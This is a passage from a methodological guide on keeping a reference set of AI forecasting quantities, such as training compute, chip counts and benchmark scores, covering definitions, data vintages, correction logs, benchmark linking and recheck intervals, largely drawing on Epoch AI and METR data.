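6. Keep every vintage, meaning each version of a figure as it stood on a given day.
7. Log every correction, with its size and the reason for it.

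### Choosing the quantities

To find the quantities that matter, a forecaster can vary each input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, and note how much the answer changes. Suppose the question is when a training run will first reach 10^28 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26. If that starting value could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the two ends of the range give dates 16 months apart at fivefold annual growth. Changing the growth rate from fourfold to sixfold moves the date by only six months. For a target of 10^30 FLOP, the same change in growth rate moves the date by 15 months, so it matters about as much as the starting value. Chip prices don't enter this calculation, so the forecaster can look them up later.

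Other quantities belong in the set because a decision depends on them. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted under human direction, advises governments to decide in advance which observations would make them change their plans. One of its examples is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. A planner who adopts that trigger needs to know the current share. The nearest published figure is the 26 percent of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads", which measures something else.

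### Definitions before numbers

People who look for a number before choosing a definition tend to accept whatever definition comes with it, and definitions can differ even within one organization. Epoch AI's list of database fields calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top 5 by training compute when it came out. *Data on AI Models* (2025), Epoch AI's overview of the same database, uses the top 10. A "highly cited" model needed over 1,000 citations in the *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier edition of Epoch AI's rules. The June 2026 rules require over 5,000, but the page that introduces the database still gives 1,000.

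Some definitions have a different effect over time even if nobody edits them. A model can qualify as notable if its training cost is at least $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. With Grok 4 at $490 million, that threshold is now about $4.9 million. A $2 million model would have qualified on cost in 2020 but wouldn't today, so the number of notable models per year is a poor measure of the amount of research.

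A definition should also cover what happens if the measure changes. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves according to the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI revises its method or rescales the index. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the person who settles the question may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Traders may need that rule, because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method on November 4.

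### Independent estimates

For example, the notes field of Epoch AI's record for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, contains two independent estimates of training compute. Meta used 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which comes to 7.7×10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 40 percent. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP. The database lists 8.1×10^23, about halfway between the two. Both estimates rely on Meta's honesty, but otherwise they use different facts.

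The same record lists a utilization of 41.9 percent. This is exactly 8.1×10^23 divided by the most those chips could have computed in that time, so it isn't a third piece of evidence for that figure. Multiplying the utilization by the chip-hours and the chips' peak speed would give 8.1×10^23 again, which someone might mistake for confirmation.

Tracing each estimate to its origin prevents this. Ten news articles that quote one Epoch AI figure count as one estimate.

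### A complete record

A reference set could record the estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 as follows. All entries except the confidence rating and the date of the next check come from Epoch AI's method page and change log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | AI computing capacity that OpenAI uses |
| Definition | Chips for research and for serving users, counted by peak 8-bit speed |
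| Left out | Computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers (could add up to about 25%) |
| Unit | H100-equivalents |
| As-of date | December 31, 2025 |
| Value | 1.74 million |
| 90% interval | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Source and vintage | Epoch AI, AI Chip Users, first release, September 3, 2026 |
| Original evidence | OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 |
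| Method | Convert power to chips, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling |
| Main assumptions | The figure means IT power (90% likely); chips start work half a quarter to two quarters after sale |
| Independent check | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million), from reported cloud spending |
| Confidence | Fairly high, since two methods agree to within 6% |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5×, by the same method |
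| Next check due | March 2026 |
| Corrections | (blank until the first revision) |

The next check was due six months before Epoch AI published the estimate. The value can't go out of date as a figure for December 31, 2025, but it was never usable as a current one. A forecaster who needs a figure for early December 2026 has to project it. The result would be about 4.8 million at the threefold annual growth Epoch AI reports for OpenAI's compute spending, or about 6.9 million at the 4.5-fold growth of 2025. The projection should have its own row and be labeled as a projection, so that nobody later mistakes it for a measurement.

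Small discrepancies are worth a note too. The method page gives the interval as 1.25 to 2.19 million in one place and 1.24 to 2.17 million in another, probably because they come from separate runs of a simulation with random inputs. Without a note, someone who finds the other interval next year will think Epoch AI has revised its estimate.

The confidence field works best with a written rule. Epoch AI labels a record "confident" if the developer reported all the details, or if the only guess is utilization, which is typically between 30 and 50 percent. Records like that of MedBERT, a medical language model, are "likely". MedBERT trained on one chip for a week, but its developers didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is "speculative" because its estimate is based on second-hand reports. The range for a speculative estimate extends by a factor of about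 31 in either direction, so the top is almost a thousand times the bottom.

Epoch AI gives each model a single confidence label, set by the least certain of its compute, size and training data. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a low confidence label because the amount of text used to train it is unknown. A small reference set can avoid this by rating the certainty of each value separately.

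Publication dates can also be uncertain. When Epoch AI knows only the month of a model's publication, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters July 1. A July 1 date could be wrong by six months, and training compute more than doubles in that time.

### When two estimates disagree

Many conflicts disappear once the forecaster compares definitions and dates. Epoch AI's database of AI models contains "3,200+" systems according to the index of its datasets, 3,545 according to the inclusion rules, and 3,731 according to the list of fields. These are counts of the same growing database at different times, and the one in the index is the oldest. Tables of computing power by country and by user can also differ and both be right. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location doesn't settle who uses it, because many owners rent their machines out over the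 internet. It shows the UK, Germany and Japan in marginal roles by location, but their companies can still rent American machines.

If two numbers use the same definition and still differ, one is probably wrong. Epoch AI has one dataset of AI chips by seller and another by owner, and their totals should be equal. Until April 2026, the total by owner was about 1 million H100-equivalents (5 percent) too high. According to the Epoch AI change log, the estimate for "Other" owners still included Oracle's Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI had already counted under Oracle. Averaging the two totals would have kept half of the error.

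When two sound estimates of the same quantity remain, a forecaster can use the better-supported one as the value and the other to check it. Epoch AI did this with OpenAI's power capacity and cloud spending.

### Vintages and corrections

The count of the world's AI chips went through several revisions in its first four months. The Epoch AI log for chip sales and the log for chip owners record these changes in 2026:

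| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Google adopted newer TPUs earlier than the model had assumed | Computing power of TPUs up 36%, number of TPUs up 5% |
| January 29 | Epoch AI fixed an error in Nvidia's prices, then raised its price assumptions | Almost none |
| March 23 | Amazon's own figure replaced an estimate | Trainium2 chips down from 2.5 million to 1.4 million |
| April 15 | Epoch AI removed the double count of Oracle's chips | Owners' total down by about 1 million H100-equivalents |
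| April 30 | Epoch AI added Nvidia chips smuggled into China | Not given |

The first vintage is the "15 million" that The Decoder reported on January 8. A forecaster who compared that vintage's figure for the TPUs' computing power with the figure from three weeks later would have found 36 percent growth, although Google had installed hardly anything in between. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a 36 percent increase takes four months. Growth rates should therefore come from two values in the same vintage.

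The second change in the table affects how much to trust the model. Epoch AI's code had used higher Nvidia prices than intended, which made the number of chips too low. With the intended prices, the model gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had shipped, so Epoch AI raised the prices again. The adjustment was reasonable, but the model's count of these chips now agrees with Nvidia's partly because Epoch AI made it agree. The match is therefore no longer an independent test, and readers can learn that only from a log of the changes.

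Test results can also be revised when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a table from the end of 2025 and 142.7 in Epoch AI's table from September 2026. That difference equals about ten days of progress at the recent rate. The new statistical method could shift scores by more, so anyone with a forecast based on the old scores should save the old table. Epoch AI updates many of its downloadable files daily, so users who will need an earlier version have to keep a dated copy.

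Changes in definitions belong in the log too. In June 2024, Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels as 90 percent intervals, so a label copied before then may not mean the same as one copied since.

Economists rely on old vintages of data, the figures as they stood at the time, when they test forecasting methods. If Faust and Wright had used today's revised figures, they would have given their models information that nobody had at the time of the forecasts.

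### An audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI capabilities from training compute and found that the published data couldn't support it, so he audited the data instead. His August 2026 preprint covers 62 systems that he chose for the purpose, so the percentages describe only that sample. One person made all the judgments about what to include.

| Published information | Open-weight systems | Closed systems |
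|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate only | 35 | 1 |
| METR time horizon only | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

The two halves of the record hardly overlap. Forecasters can safely ignore the systems with missing data only if the gaps are random. Here, ignoring them would remove most of the closed systems, which are the ones a forecast of the frontier is about.

Only the developers can fill the gap for closed systems with any precision. METR could fill the gap for the 35 open models without any disclosure, by downloading and testing them. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open models repeatedly. Testing even ten would more than double the number of systems with both values, though the weakest might fail nearly every task.

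Costa also counted where the numbers came from. Of 71 substantive measurements, 52 (73 percent) came from METR's time-horizon program, and only six had appeared in peer-reviewed publications. To express this concentration as a number, he used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each source's share:

H = Σ sᵢ²

effective number of sources = 1/H

If two sources each supply half of the measurements, H is 0.5 and the effective number of sources is 2. Costa's record had 16 sources, but its H was 0.542, so it was about as diverse as a record with 1.85 equal sources.

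The true concentration may be a little lower. METR had tested 26 of the systems and published two horizons for each, at 50 and 80 percent success. Since 52 is twice 26, Costa probably counted both, although they come from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58 percent, and raise the effective number of sources to about 2.9, which is still very few.

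### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test gets a new version, a forecaster has to decide whether to join the two series. Costa's equation for this is

g(Y_new) = α + β g(Y_old) + ε

where Y_old and Y_new are the same system's results on the two versions, g is the scale, and ε is the scatter that the line doesn't explain. For time horizons, g is a logarithm to base 2, so one unit is one doubling. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, 2^α, and converting old values is easy.

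Costa fitted the equation to seven systems that METR had run on both suites and found a β of 1.206. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one, so growth also looks faster on the new suite. Dividing the old suite's doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR measured on the new suite.

With only seven systems, β is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, and leaving out a single system gives estimates from 1.126 to 1.275. If one model's horizon was 32 times another's on the old suite, the ratio on the new suite would be 65 at the central estimate of β and would range from 34 to 124 across the 95 percent interval.

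The standard error of a fitted slope shows what would help:

SE(β) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here, s is the typical scatter around the line, each xᵢ is a system's old result on the chosen scale, and x̄ is their average. Each additional system adds a term to the sum, which makes the error smaller. Costa calculates that with seven systems, a departure from 1 must be about 0.25 or more to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Detecting a departure of 0.10 would take about 31 systems with the same scatter and spread.

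Doubling the spread of the old results helps as much as quadrupling the number of systems, because the distances from the average are squared. METR could learn more from one very weak model and one very strong one than from several in the middle, as long as the old suite can still measure the strong one.

The fit also ignores errors in the old horizons. Random errors like these usually flatten a fitted line, so the true β could be higher than 1.206. Costa acknowledges that a method allowing for errors in both variables would be better.

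Whether percentage scores on an old and a new test differ by a constant depends on the scale used to compare them. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 in log-odds, 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. The scores therefore appear to differ by a constant only in log-odds, where the slope is close to 1. But MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so the two tests aren't equivalent on any scale.

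A reference set should therefore keep the old and new versions of a test as separate series, along with the results of every system tested on both. If a forecast needs one long series, the converted values should have a range that includes the uncertainty in β. Alternatively, a forecaster can use the curves Epoch AI fits for each test, which give a model's expected score at any level of Epoch's capabilities index. The curves can be used to estimate what a new model would have scored on a test that nobody runs any more, but the estimate is no more accurate than the fitted curve.

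### When to check again

Suppose a value is correct to within a factor of u when it is new, and the quantity grows by a factor of g each year. The error from age alone reaches u after

ln u / ln g years

A forecaster who uses the value as a current one should look for a replacement by then.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Known to within | Out of date after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 1.5× | 3 months |
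| Training compute, "confident" label | 5× | 3× | 8 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 1.5× | 5 months |
| OpenAI's compute | 3× to 4.5× | 1.3× | 2 to 3 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.5× | 1 year |

For an index that rises by a fixed amount each year, the interval between updates, in years, is the margin of error divided by the annual rise. For example, a capability score known to within 3.5 points needs updating after three months if it rises 14 points a year.

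By this rule, more accurate values expire sooner. A figure for training compute that is accurate to 10 percent lasts three weeks, while one that could be wrong by a factor of 10 lasts 17 months. The rough figure lasts longer only because its age takes longer to matter compared with its other faults, so anyone who finds a more accurate figure in the meantime should use it.

Projecting a value forward keeps it usable for longer, because the error then comes only from not knowing the growth rate exactly. If training compute grows between fourfold and sixfold a year and the forecaster assumes fivefold, the projection will be off by at most a factor of 1.25 after a year. At that rate, the error takes nearly two years to reach a factor of 1.5, while a value that isn't projected forward would be off by that much in three months. This works only if growth has stayed in that range, which the forecaster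 can't know without checking.

Quantities that move in jumps need more than scheduled checks. The best score on a test can double in a day, as METR's 80 percent horizon did in May 2026. Each record should also list the events that call for an immediate check, such as a new leading model, a quarterly earnings report or a new version of the test. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI develops quickly, and that monitoring should look more like quantitative finance, with many imperfect indicators updated in real time. That makes sense for a government, but someone making a forecast about 2035 has little use for daily figures.

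### Four working examples

Epoch AI's collections are the closest thing to a public reference set for AI, and they take a lot of work to maintain. A program searches the web for new models each week, and staff add others by hand. The most prominent models usually get an entry within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The collections include notes on the reasoning behind a figure for 1,690 models, which would take one person most of a year to write at an hour per model. Epoch AI uses a language model for some of the routine work. It identifies the number format used in training, and was wrong for 4 percent of a sample of 192 models. Even so, only 38 percent of the models have a training compute figure and 6 percent have a cost.

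Stanford's AI Index comes out every spring. Each edition is a fixed record that anyone can cite, which is convenient for checking old forecasts. But a figure for December is about four months old in April, and about 16 months old when the next edition replaces it. Training compute rises 8.5-fold in 16 months if it grows fivefold a year.

ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stores the successive versions of US economic statistics. An economist can look up what the official growth figure for a quarter was on any given day. Statistical agencies produce the estimates and publish them on a schedule, so software can do most of the archiving. This method suits the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use, but no agency publishes a quarterly figure for the largest training run. An archive also shows only that a number changed, not which version was right.

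BioNumbers is a database of quantities in biology, such as the size of a bacterium or the speed at which a cell makes protein. For each entry, a curator has to read a paper and record the organism, the source and often the conditions of the measurement. Papers can give different values for the same property, and the user has to choose among them. AI test results need the same care with conditions, because the harness can change a score so much. BioNumbers can largely do without a schedule for rechecking its values, but an AI reference set needs one because some AI quantities can double in five months.

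| Collection | Where most of the labor goes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's databases | Finding models and estimating missing figures | Closed models; rules that differ between pages |
| AI Index | One large edition a year | Fast-growing quantities |
| ALFRED | Storing each release of official data | Quantities without an official source |
| BioNumbers | Reading papers and noting conditions | Values that change from year to year |

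A private set takes much less work because its owner can draw on all of these. If five of its twenty values need checking every three months and the other fifteen once a year, the owner makes 35 checks a year. At two hours each, that is less than two weeks of work.

### Where the facts come from

Developers now disclose less about individual models. For example, compute figures are missing for the closed models of 2026. Over the same period, outsiders have learned more about whole companies, including OpenAI's power capacity, Amazon's chip count and Anthropic's accounts. Estimates of a company's total resources are therefore improving, while estimates of how much it used for a single model are getting worse.

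Securities law requires companies to disclose some of the best figures about themselves, and these can also be used to estimate figures for other companies. Epoch AI wanted to know how much computing Meta was renting from CoreWeave, a cloud company, under a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's report for the first quarter of 2026 showed revenue of about $2 billion. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45 and 20 percent of that revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10 percent. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, or about a third of the contract's full rate.

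Such reports are often vague. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers, but gave no number. The company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

AI laws also require developers to report relevant facts, but those reports aren't necessarily public. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Even a complete public list of these models would give a forecaster only a lower limit on each model's training compute, and Grok 4 used 50 times that limit. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

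Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track how much of their research is done by AI, using a standard format so that they could share the figures if coordination became necessary. They expect companies to hesitate, because the first to publish might help its rivals or attract regulators. Industry-wide voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by a government might overcome this reluctance. Sarma and colleagues also want public and philanthropic funding for testing outside the companies, which would reduce the dependence on METR that Costa found.

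Developers could help forecasters a great deal by disclosing only which tenfold band a model's training compute falls into, such as 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The middle of the band would be within a factor of about 3 of the true value. That is as accurate as the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident", and far better than the factor of 31 for a model like GPT-4.
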